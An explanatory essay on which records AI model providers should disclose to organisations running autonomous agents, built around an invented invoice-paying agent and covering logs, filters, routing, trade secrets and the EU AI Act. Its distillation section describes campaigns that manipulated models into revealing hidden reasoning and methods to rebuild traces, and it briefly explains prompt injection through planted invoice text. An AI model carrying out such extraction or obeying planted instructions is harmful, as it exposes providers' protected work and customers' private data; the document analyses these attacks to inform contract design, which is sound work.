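# What AI model providers should disclose to organisations that run autonomous agents: drafting a minimum set

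## What an operator can see of a hosted AI agent, and what it has to answer for

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools and acting without a person's approval of each step. Few of the organisations that use agents build the language model inside them. They rent it: the model runs on the servers of the company that developed it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the organisation reaches it over the internet. The company that develops and serves the model is the provider. The organisation that puts the agent to work, and answers to customers, auditors and courts for what it does, is the operator. (The EU AI Act calls this organisation the "deployer" and gives "operator" a wider meaning, so a contract that borrows from the Act should define both words.)

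The model provider and the operator see different things, and the provider holds information that the operator needs to explain the agent's conduct. The provider also has commercial and security reasons to withhold some of that information, including the fear that a rival will train its own model on the provider's outputs, which is known as distillation. Someone drafting a disclosure clause has to decide which records and documents the provider should hand over despite these reasons. It helps to know where records are created as an agent works and who can read them.

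### One invoice, followed through

An invented but ordinary case is a wholesaler whose finance department uses an agent to read and pay several hundred supplier invoices a month. Under the finance director's rules, the agent may pay an invoice on its own if the invoice matches a purchase order and is for less than €10,000. A person approves anything larger.

The agent uses a hosted model to read text and choose the next step. Software called the harness gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and keeps its history. A tool call is the model's request to take an action. The wholesaler's tools connect the agent to the accounts mailbox, the purchasing system, the register of suppliers and the bank's payment interface. The agent can also pass part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent.

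One morning the wholesaler receives an invoice for €8,400 from a packaging supplier it has used for years. The invoice gives a new bank account number.

The mail server logs the message, and the harness builds a request to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a payment agent on the same interface would work the same way. The request consists mainly of instructions, a list of tools and a list of messages. The provider's server arranges these into the prompt that the model reads, and adds its own system message with the highest priority. So from the first step, the wholesaler's copy of the request differs from the prompt.

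The model then writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces for itself while working, and issues a tool call to look up the purchase order. In Bolin's example, the harness receives a readable summary of the reasoning, an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and the tool call in plain text with its arguments and an identifier. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the history and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model stops issuing tool calls, which may take hundreds of calls. Each call leaves a second record in the system it reaches. The purchasing system logs a query from the agent's account, but not the reason for it.

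The new account number does not match the supplier register, so the agent starts a subagent to check it. The subagent reports that the change looks genuine. The agent updates the register and orders the payment, and because €8,400 is below the limit, nobody in finance reviews it. The bank logs the payment order but has never seen the invoice. The agent then sends the accounts clerk a closing message that the invoice has been paid. Bolin points out that every turn ends with such a message, even though the agent's main output is often the change it made along the way. A clerk who reads only the closing message may never learn that the supplier's bank details changed.

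| Step | Record | Who holds it | Can the operator read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice arrives | Mail log and the invoice | Operator | Yes |
| Harness builds the request | Instructions, tool list, message history | Whoever runs the harness | Yes if the harness runs on its own systems; otherwise as far as the provider allows |
| Server assembles the prompt | Full prompt, with the provider's system message | Provider | Only its own part |
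| Model reasons | Reasoning trace | Provider; the operator may hold an encrypted copy | A summary at most |
| Tool call | Tool name, arguments, result, time | Whoever runs the harness, and the owner of the tool | Yes for tools that it runs itself |
| Subagent starts | Delegation message and the subagent's own calls | Whoever runs the harness | The calls, usually; the message, sometimes |
| Payment goes out | Payment order and status | Bank and operator | Yes |
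| Turn ends | Closing message and usage counts | Operator and provider | Yes |

### The same agent in three settings

Where the harness runs mostly determines how much of that table the operator is responsible for. OpenAI offers developers three main arrangements, which illustrate the range well.

With a bare model interface, the wholesaler writes the harness itself. Its application runs the loop, stores the history and executes most tools. Everything sent to or received from the provider passes through the wholesaler's code, so the wholesaler can log all of it. It cannot see the provider's additions to the prompt, the full reasoning, or what happens inside tools that the provider hosts, such as web search.

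In the second arrangement, the provider supplies the harness and the operator runs it. The traffic still passes through the operator's systems, and the operator can read the harness's rules if the code is open. For example, the model-specific instructions that come with the command-line version of Codex are in a public repository, according to Bolin. Someone still has to configure logging to keep a record of what the operator can see. OpenAI (2026) described how it does this for Codex inside the company, where it is an operator as well as a provider. Ordinary security logs recorded that a program had started or a file had changed, but not why. The Codex logs add the user's prompt, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections that the policy allowed or blocked. OpenAI's security team uses them to tell a harmless mistake from something that needs escalation. The list of what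 the team inspects does not include full reasoning traces, which is some evidence that a useful investigation can start without them, although OpenAI, unlike its customers, could presumably obtain them if it had to.

The third arrangement moves the harness to the provider's cloud. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a setup in which the customer's application sends tasks and receives events and output, while OpenAI runs the harness. The wholesaler now reads what the provider chooses to record about the loop instead of watching it directly.

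An operator can sometimes see a good deal of what a hosted agent does. OpenAI's *Tracing* includes an example in which one agent and two subagents spent 1 minute 37 seconds on a task. The trace lists 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, each under the agent that made it, with times and recorded inputs and outputs. Customers can export the traces in a standard format. According to *Inspect sessions and track usage*, Anthropic gives customers a transcript with tool calls, their inputs and their results, along with every raw event on a thread.

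Some of the information an operator needs may be missing, because OpenAI attaches "when recorded" or "when available" to several fields, including the agent's instructions and the model used. OpenAI builds traces only after a turn has ended, so an operator who wants to stop a payment in progress needs the live event stream. Export works only after the organisation has enabled it, and exporting once does not set up delivery of later traces. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* adds that the customer interface does not show when a command's output has been cut short, so an investigator who finds half a file listing in the log cannot tell that the rest is missing.

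The operator's most important design choice is where the agent's tools run. OpenAI's *Architecture* distinguishes function tools, which run in the customer's own code, from tools on remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. If the wholesaler makes payment a function tool, its own server receives every payment request, with the amount and the account number, and can log or refuse it. If payment is a remote MCP tool, the harness can call it directly, and the order could go from OpenAI's cloud to the bank without passing through the wholesaler's systems. The wholesaler would then depend on two other companies for the record of its own payment.

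The setting also determines who keeps the record. OpenAI offers some customers of the bare interface Zero Data Retention, under which it does not store their data. Bolin explains that the encrypted reasoning still works for these customers because OpenAI keeps the decryption key and the customer sends the ciphertext back with each request. After an incident, the operator may therefore hold reasoning that it cannot read, while OpenAI has the key but no copy of the ciphertext. In the cloud-run service, OpenAI retains the session and does not offer Zero Data Retention, even to a customer that supplies its own machines for the agent to work on. More evidence therefore survives, but it is on OpenAI's servers.

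### What usually stays hidden

Some things remain out of the operator's sight in all three settings, or come into view only in part.

**The provider's own instructions.** In the cloud-run service, the wholesaler's instructions to its agent are added to what OpenAI's *Agents*, the service's reference page, calls "default base instructions". The instructions field contains only the wholesaler's part. If the base text told the agent to finish tasks without bothering the user, for example, that could help explain why it never asked anyone about the new bank account. A subagent adds another layer, since messages between agents in this service may be in plain text or encrypted.

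**Which model answered.** Providers can send a request to a model other than the one the operator named. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes one way this happens. If a safety filter declines a request and the customer has switched on automatic fallback, Anthropic's server tries the same request on another model. For about an hour afterwards, it may send later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute, without the marker that announced the first switch. Each response names the model that produced it, so a wholesaler can log the right model by copying the name from there. If its log copies the name from its own settings file instead, it will record the wrong model whenever a substitute answers. OpenAI's reference page, by contrast, describes the model field of a cloud-run agent as the *requested* name.

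**The reasoning trace.** Anthropic says that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." According to its *Thinking* page, customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the company's newer models the field is empty unless they ask for the summary. An operator that never changed the default on those models has no readable reasoning on file.

**Safety filters.** A filter that blocks or alters a request changes what the agent does, and the operator may not know that the filter exists. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would make visible a set of previously hidden safeguards in its Claude Fable 5 model, aimed at people using it to develop rival models. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Anthropic's interface now returns a category with most refusals, and one category covers the development of rival models. So a provider can tell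 a customer that a filter was triggered, and on what subject, without publishing how the filter works. Anthropic also warns that legitimate life-science work can trigger its biology filter, and an invoice from a laboratory supplier might conceivably do so too.

**Context management.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. In Codex, Bolin writes, the shortened history includes an encrypted item that carries the model's understanding of what went before. An operator with a good log still has the original messages, but cannot tell which of them survived in a form the model could use. It therefore cannot tell whether the finance director's rule about purchase orders was still available to the model by the two-hundredth tool call.

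### From visibility to accountability

The usual framing comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. The paper distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. The distinction is useful to a drafter because much of what an operator needs is visibility in this sense, and a provider can supply it without explaining how the model works internally.

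Chan and colleagues assessed three kinds of measure: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An agent identifier marks an action as the work of an agent, or of one particular agent. The wholesaler's payment order could carry one in its header, and the bank could refuse orders that lack it. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's permissions, its tools and the parties responsible for it. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can pause them. It needs no stored log, so even an operator that keeps few records can use it, but it catches only what someone knew to look for in advance. Activity logs record inputs and outputs for use after an incident. They can range from a summary to a record of every step, and they may have to be kept after the agent is retired, because some harms take a long time to surface.

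Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that runs an agent and serves it to others, so the wholesaler in the example would be a "user". They observe that the deployer sees inputs and outputs by default and is therefore well placed to keep the logs. This is convenient for regulators and the public, the readers they had in mind. But for an operator such as the wholesaler, it means that the best evidence about its agent may sit with a supplier that does not share its duty to explain. Chan and colleagues offered their measures as options rather than recommending immediate adoption, and asked for more research on feasibility and side effects.

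Later guidance for agents calls the logging part of this auditability, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Under this guidance, whoever builds the agent designs logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outcomes and reasoning. The operator adapts that logging to its business, protects it against tampering and sets alarms on it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent from one agent to the next. In the cloud-run setting, the provider runs that layer, so an operator has a fair basis for asking it for subagent records.

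Suppose the packaging supplier writes a month later to ask where its money is. The operator will have to reconstruct what happened and answer six questions, first for its finance director and then perhaps for an auditor or an insurer.

1. **What did the agent do?** It took two steps that changed something, the edit to the supplier register and the payment order. The answer needs their times, arguments and results, and any failed attempts.
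2. **On whose authority?** The director's rule covered payments below €10,000. Whether it also covered changes to bank details is a different matter, and the agent's technical ability to edit the register does not settle it.
3. **On what instructions?** The wholesaler's text was one source. The provider's base instructions, the message to the subagent and the invoice itself were others. A dishonest sender can plant commands in a document for an agent to read, an attack called prompt injection, so the investigator needs the exact text that reached the model.
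4. **With which model version?** This means the model that answered, with its date or version number, and the version of the harness. Without them nobody can test whether the fault would happen again.
5. **Within which limits?** The spending limit, the agent's permissions and the provider's filters all count here, as does any record of whether one of them fired.
6. **Who was affected?** The supplier was, and possibly other suppliers whose details the agent changed in the same weeks under the same settings.

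The wholesaler can answer for the actions, the authority and the people affected largely from its own systems, as long as its tools run there. It also has a record of its own limits, but it needs the provider to tell it about the filters. It depends on the provider for the instructions and the model version in every setting, so a negotiator with little leverage should ask for those two first. Some operators must also keep logs by law, in addition to the items on this list.

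Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue against logging everything for review after an incident, because detailed logs expose workers' actions, private records and login credentials to developers and auditors who do not need them. A complete trace of the accounts agent's work would be more valuable to a fraudster than the mailbox, because it would hold every supplier's bank details, the hours at which each clerk approved payments, and any unrelated email the agent opened while looking for an invoice.

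Their second objection is that logs do little for the people affected by an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, 6 a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 a way to undo or repair the action, and 1 a way for an affected person to challenge it. One person coded the documents, which were hand-picked, and the figures describe what the documents show, which may be less than what the systems contain. They do support the narrower point that detailed records and a route to redress are separate things, and that system builders have so far written much more about the records. The study did not measure harm from excessive logging, so that half of the case rests on argument. A serious counterargument is that nobody knows before an incident which details will matter.

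Both papers in effect separate keeping a record from reading it. Chan and colleagues would limit the number of records each party can see, and the detail in them, to the least that serves its legitimate purpose. Shi and DiFranzo want one record per action, with a different view for each role and the same identifier on every view, so that a later explanation cannot diverge from the event. The packaging supplier would see the payment that concerned it, the authority the wholesaler claims for that payment, and where to send a complaint. The auditor would also see the permissions and the model version. An engineer at the provider might need the failing tool call with the bank details masked.

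Views of this kind limit who reads the record but not what goes into it. The six questions can serve as a rough filter for the contents. A field that helps answer none of them needs some other reason to be in the log. The exact text of the invoice passes easily, but a screenshot of every mailbox page the agent scrolled past probably does not.

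## Weigh the provider's reasons for secrecy

When an operator asks for the records behind those six questions, the provider may withhold some of them as trade secrets, or because releasing them would help someone copy or attack the model. Both reasons are sometimes good, but they are much stronger for some records than for others. A contract that lets the provider withhold "proprietary information" in general therefore allows more secrecy than it needs to.

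### What the law counts as a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers almost any business or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, is similar. It protects information that has commercial value because people in the field do not generally know it or have easy access to it, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the Directive, a combination of well-known parts can also be a secret.

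Under both definitions, information can remain a trade secret after others have seen it. A manufacturer can show a formula to a supplier under a confidentiality agreement and keep its trade secret, because the agreement counts as a reasonable step to protect it. A supplier that then publishes the formula breaks the law. Protection ends when the holder tells people who have no duty to keep the information confidential, as the US Supreme Court explained in a 1984 case about pesticide data. So trade secrecy alone is not enough reason to refuse a request from a named operator or auditor who is willing to sign such an agreement. The provider still has to explain what could go wrong if it shared the information on those terms.

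A confidentiality agreement can sometimes protect what a provider discloses. If a clerk at the wholesaler posts a confidential document online, the provider can sue, but its rivals will have read the document by then. Each new recipient adds to that risk. A provider that shows the same document to 50,000 customers on click-through terms may also struggle to convince a court that it took reasonable steps to keep the contents secret. Confidentiality agreements therefore work best for a few named readers, and a drafter should not rely on them to protect a document that goes to every customer.

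The definitions of a trade secret have limits that help the operator. The US definition covers information only if other people could obtain economic value from it. A provider that wants to hide a poor test result, such as its model misreading one invoice in fifty, would have to explain how a rival could gain economically from knowing it.

Trade secret law also may not protect a provider against a rival that buys access to a model and learns from its answers, which explains why providers rely so heavily on technical barriers. US law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret, and EU law allows people to study and test a product they lawfully hold, unless a valid duty such as a contract term forbids it. The rival has more clearly broken the provider's terms of use, which is how *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the industry body Frontier Model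 Forum, describes the usual case.

### Who would gain from each item

The items providers withhold differ in what an outsider could do with them. The order below is a judgement, and a provider could reasonably argue for moving an item up or down a place.

| Item | What a competitor would gain | What an attacker would gain | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | The working model, without the cost of training it | A copy whose safeguards can be stripped out | Highest |
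| Training methods and data recipes | A way past years of costly trial and error | Little directly | Very high |
| Reasoning traces | Training material for its own model | Clues about safeguards, and private data from the task | High in bulk, much lower for one trace |
| Safety filters | Some saved engineering | A guide to evasion | High for rules and thresholds, low for the fact that a filter fired |
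| Routing rules (which model answers which request) | Hints about costs and capacity | A way to steer requests to a weaker model | Medium for the rules, low for the name of the model that answered |
| System prompts (the provider's standing instructions) | Some product know-how | Wording to work around | Low to medium |
| Evaluation results | A score to beat | A list of weak spots, if the results are detailed | Low, except for weaknesses that nobody has fixed |

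Providers have the strongest reasons to keep weights and training methods secret, and they can answer all six questions without disclosing either. An operator can concede both in the first meeting without losing anything it needs, and it can fairly ask for something in return.

The rules behind filters and routing are sensitive, but the operator mostly needs a record of events, such as when a filter fired and which invoice triggered it. A provider may well refuse a contractual request for "information about safety filters" but would probably agree to supply "a record of each filter decision that affected our agent".

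The case for keeping system prompts secret is weaker than some providers would argue. OpenAI already publishes the model-specific instructions for the command-line version of Codex, so it would have to explain why the base instructions for its cloud service should be treated differently. The cloud instructions may describe security measures, for instance, but OpenAI could remove those lines and disclose the rest.

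Reasoning traces are the hard case because they may help an operator explain what its agent did, but they are also what someone trying to copy the model most wants. How much protection they deserve depends on how distillation works and on what a copier can do without them.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a model called the teacher supplies examples, and a model called the student learns from them. The process has five steps.

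1. The student's developer collects tasks, such as several thousand mathematics problems or programming jobs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning or reasoning summaries it can get.
3. It discards poor examples, such as code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The penalty for an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the student assigns to the saved text. Training adjusts the student's weights to make that penalty smaller.
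5. It may add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and earns a reward for correct results.

Step 4 shows why reasoning is more valuable than answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to imitate, while a reasoning trace records how the model reached that number. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that, in its experiments, traces from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning, averaged about 6,100 tokens. The reasoning summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median of about 590.

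Much distillation is ordinary engineering. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes how it is commonly used to produce many kinds of training examples and to pass a specific skill, such as coding, from a stronger model to a weaker one. Companies do both with their own models. Providers object to *adversarial* distillation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the "systematic and unauthorized" use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another.

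That report, from September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning itself. The attackers manipulated the model into reproducing protected reasoning where they could read it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the timeline. OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern, from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

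OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It published no evidence for this and told Johnson it was withholding further details "for security reasons". The prompt count measures attempts and doesn't show how many succeeded. The report is good evidence that someone wanted the traces badly enough to organise thousands of accounts, but weaker evidence about who they were or what they got.

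In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of obtaining billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies added that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found passwords and personal data in some of it. An operator therefore has its own reason to want raw traces protected, because they may contain its customers' private data.

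### How much protection hidden reasoning gives

OpenAI says it has largely closed this route. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, compares two models released about two months apart. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also reports.

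The test was fairly demanding. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), explains that six attacking models adapted their approach to what they saw, using only information available to an outside customer. As a rough illustration, if the success rates of 54% and 0.2% held outside the laboratory, 16,000 attempts would have yielded about 8,600 traces from the older model and about 32 from the newer one. But the model and the safeguards changed together, so the figures do not show which change lowered the success rate.

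In the same report, OpenAI tried to measure how much someone copying a model gains from exact reasoning traces. It trained two student models from the same starting model on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One learned from the teacher's full reasoning traces and the other from the summaries that customers can see. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, the student trained on full traces scored 36.0% and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, another security test, they scored 38.4% and 30.6% respectively.

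Those results are for students that could write up to about 520,000 tokens while working. With a limit of about 16,000, the order on ExploitBench reversed, with 18.0% for the student with summaries and 13.6% for the student with full traces. So exact traces helped most when the student had room to reason at length. 日本時事新聞 gives no score for the starting model, so readers cannot tell how much either student learned from its teacher. The comparison does support the claim that a copier with summaries alone ended up with a noticeably weaker model for long security tasks.

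Zhang and colleagues asked whether a copier could make up for the missing reasoning traces. They trained a helper model on an open model's visible reasoning to expand a summary and an answer into full reasoning. They then gave it 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini and trained two small student models, Qwen and Llama, on the reasoning it generated. The table gives the students' percentage scores on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

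| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Rebuilt traces, without using the summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |
| Rebuilt traces, using the summaries | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
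| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

The paper highlights Llama's rise on MATH500 from 16.4% with answers and summaries to 52.4% with rebuilt traces. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because training on answers and summaries had badly damaged the student. The gain over the untouched Llama, which scored 42.1%, is about ten points. The last row shows results for traces from DeepSeek-R1, the open model that supplied the helper's training material and is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini. In three of the four columns, students trained on these freely available traces did as well as or better than those trained on the rebuilt ones. Someone who wanted a better small model for mathematics could therefore have trained one without using OpenAI's model at all.

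The method should matter more when the hidden model is much stronger than any open model. Zhang and colleagues simulated that gap by training the helper on a far weaker open model. Qwen then scored 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 19.7% when it learned from the weak model's own traces, but Llama's gain on MATH500 disappeared (48.3% compared with 48.8%). Collecting the 10,000 responses cost $173.28, so price is no obstacle.

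Hiding traces thus makes copying harder and the copy worse but doesn't prevent it, and the size of the effect depends on the subject. The provider's case is strongest for programming and security work, where OpenAI found a clear advantage for exact traces, while rebuilt ones did not improve either of Zhang and colleagues' student models on a coding test. It is weakest for school and competition mathematics. Neither experiment involved office work such as matching invoices to purchase orders. A rival would probably learn little from a trace of that work, although OpenAI argues that models can learn skills that carry over to other tasks from large numbers of full traces of permitted ones.

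The table also shows that students trained on rebuilt traces scored between two and five points higher with summaries than without them. This is a rough measure of how much sharing summaries harms the provider. The harm is real, but far too small to justify giving customers no account of the reasoning at all.

The risk of distillation also depends on how many traces a provider releases. Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500 after training on 5,000 rebuilt traces, which was worse than with no further training, and 80.8% after training on 15,000. An investigator who wants to know why the agent accepted a new bank account needs only the traces from one morning. The provider's distillation argument applies only to a standing feed of every trace, so the provider can refuse that feed and still release a few traces for a specific incident.

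Stronger safeguards also burden honest customers. On the newer OpenAI models, if an application shortens or edits earlier parts of a conversation, the service discards the reasoning that followed, and the customer pays for the model to reason again. OpenAI did not say how often its filters block legitimate requests. Anthropic, which announced similar measures in October, put its rate below 0.1% and acknowledged that it charges for requests it blocks.

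Terms of use have also become stricter. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's revised policy, in force since 20 November, forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by someone acting for another party or with no plan to train a model. A consultant hired by the wholesaler after the bad payment who tries to get the model to repeat its reasoning could well be in breach. If the operator is not allowed to inspect the reasoning, the contract should specify whom the operator can ask about it.

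### When a claim to secrecy should give way

Some legal scholars analyse corporate secrecy using principal-agent theory, the economics of relationships in which one party (the agent, which need not be software) acts for another and knows more than the other does. They argue that companies that build or use decision-making systems act partly on the public's behalf, and that secrecy lets them hide when they have done so badly. Even an accurate trade-secret claim can conceal a biased or careless design, so the company should not be the only judge of its own claim.

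The scholars also argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing. A company can release information in stages, with more to follow if a problem appears. It can release part of a document, pass the whole to an intermediary, or show different versions to different readers. Someone who defends complete secrecy has to show that each of these options would do harm, which is much harder than showing that full publication would. The scholars therefore think secrecy is justified for far less information than companies usually claim. They expect a company can ordinarily disclose its main design parameters and the general characteristics of its training data without revealing its methods to rivals.

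If a system's errors fall much more heavily on one group of people, or run strongly in one direction, the presumption is that the company must disclose more. The company can rebut this presumption, but it bears the burden of proof.

The wholesaler could write a version of this into its contract. Suppose that over three months its agent wrongly holds up 40 of 400 invoices from foreign suppliers (10%) and 6 of 600 from domestic ones (1%). The clause would require the provider to hand over more material about the agent, perhaps its test results on foreign-language documents, unless the provider could show that the wholesaler's own instruction to check foreign bank accounts twice had caused the difference.

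This adaptation has two weaknesses. First, the operator can compute error rates only if it already has a log of the agent's decisions and a way to tell which were wrong, so it must receive some records without any trigger. Second, a single catastrophic payment has no error pattern, so for incidents of that kind the contract needs a separate trigger, such as a loss above a stated sum or harm to an outside party.

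The idea also stretches the original argument, which is about duties to the public, to cover a commercial customer. A provider may say that a wholesaler should bargain for what it wants, since it could take its business elsewhere. That is reasonable where several providers compete on disclosure, but less so where all of them withhold the same things, as the leading ones now do with raw reasoning.

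### Redactions that nobody checks

Partial disclosure usually means a document with passages removed. The reader cannot tell whether a missing passage contains a filter threshold that would help a fraudster or a test result that would embarrass the provider. Unless someone outside the provider compares the redacted document with the original, the provider can remove both kinds of passage and give the same reason for each.

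California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a typical disclosure rule, lets developers redact published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the character of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This makes a later check possible, but the publication duty does not require an outsider to routinely compare the redacted and full versions.

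An operator can ask for more than this without giving the provider much extra work. When someone sues a US agency for withholding documents from a freedom-of-information request, the agency often has to give the court an itemised list of what it withheld and why. A provider could supply a similar list with each redacted document, stating for each redaction the type of information, the harm it fears, who would cause that harm, and when the reason will no longer apply. For example, a filter rule may not need protection once the provider has replaced it. The list would commit the provider to specific reasons, which somebody could test by reading the full text in confidence. Without that check, the list would not prove that the redactions are honest.

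### What the provider can say in reply

The provider's best argument for secrecy is that a confidentiality agreement deters a company with assets and a reputation, but offers little security against a thief who breaks into an operator's log store or a customer who opened an account under a false name. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives an example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning and looks harmless by itself. The campaign becomes apparent only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. So a provider often cannot tell from one request whether a customer is honest or trying to copy its model, and anything it discloses to every account holder also reaches the people trying to copy it.

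A leak may also harm people outside the contract. The Frontier Model Forum points out that someone who copies a model can reproduce its abilities without its safety measures. If the copied skill is finding flaws in software, the victims are whoever runs that software, and no damages clause between provider and wholesaler compensates them. This is a good reason to keep weights and large collections of traces away from operators altogether, but it hardly justifies withholding the name of the model that answered or the time at which a filter fired.

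A separate worry is that people who know a rule may game it by changing their behaviour to get a result they do not deserve. A fraudster who learned that the wholesaler's agent pays invoices below €10,000 without review would send one for €9,900. But gaming is possible only if the information reaches someone who wants to misuse it and can change what the rule checks. A fraudster can change an invoice amount much more easily than a supplier's ten-year payment history. The risk is small if the provider tells the operator's auditor about a filter, but considerable if it tells every user of the agent.

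Providers can also argue that individually harmless details can reveal a secret when combined. One customer's record of which model answered reveals little, but a rival that pooled such records from a thousand customers might work out the routing rules. The EU definition supports this argument because it protects combinations as well as parts. However, a ban on sharing the records with other operators, except for legal claims and safety reports, would remove most of the risk from pooling.

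The cost of handling requests is perhaps the most serious objection for a small operator. A provider with many thousands of business customers cannot weigh a reasoned request from each of them for each document, so it will either refuse them all or answer only the customers with the largest contracts. An operator of the wholesaler's size is better served by a short list of records that every business customer receives without asking, with individual requests reserved for incidents.

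## Establish what law and procurement rules already require

An operator should not use its bargaining power to get what the provider already owes it by law. European and American rules entitle many operators to documents about the model. But they provide very little information about what an agent did at a particular time, and the strictest of them do not cover an agent that pays invoices. Operators therefore have to get most of the answers to the six questions through the contract.

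### Why most office and coding agents are not high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 reserves its most demanding duties for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), or if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

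Paying suppliers and writing software are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agent that does either can stay outside the high-risk class, even if it moves millions of euros without a person's approval. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that the Act's logging rules cover a high-risk system while it operates, but do not automatically cover the tool that developed it. A coding agent that helps write recruitment software may therefore not be subject to rules that apply to the recruitment software.

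The wholesaler could bring its agent into the high-risk class with a single new instruction. Annex III covers ranking job applicants, evaluating workers' performance and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. It might be enough to ask the agent to report how quickly each clerk approves payments, or to decide whether a self-employed café owner may buy on credit. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

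A company that changes a general agent's purpose in this way becomes its "provider" under the Act. The Act uses that word for whoever develops an AI system and sells it, or puts it into use, under its own name, so the provider can be the wholesaler. "System provider" is a clearer name for this role and leaves "provider" for the model company.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, so many older summaries give the wrong dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

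Hosted agents change more often than most products. The amendments do not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change of design, and an operator cannot raise the question if it is not told about the replacement. The amendments also mention agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. That code affects which bodies may assess an agent that is already high-risk, but it does not make agents high-risk.

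### Logs that somebody controls

Suppose the wholesaler builds a second agent directly on the model interface to rank job applicants. This agent is high-risk, and the wholesaler is both its system provider and its operator.

Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system's operation and the system after its release. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Providers of other systems have to work out which events serve those purposes.

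Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of "events", which leaves room for argument about what must be recorded. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A provider could reply that "events" covers delegation messages but not the quality of a manager's oversight. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog and are proposing their own log format, note that the rules define no format for an agent's session.

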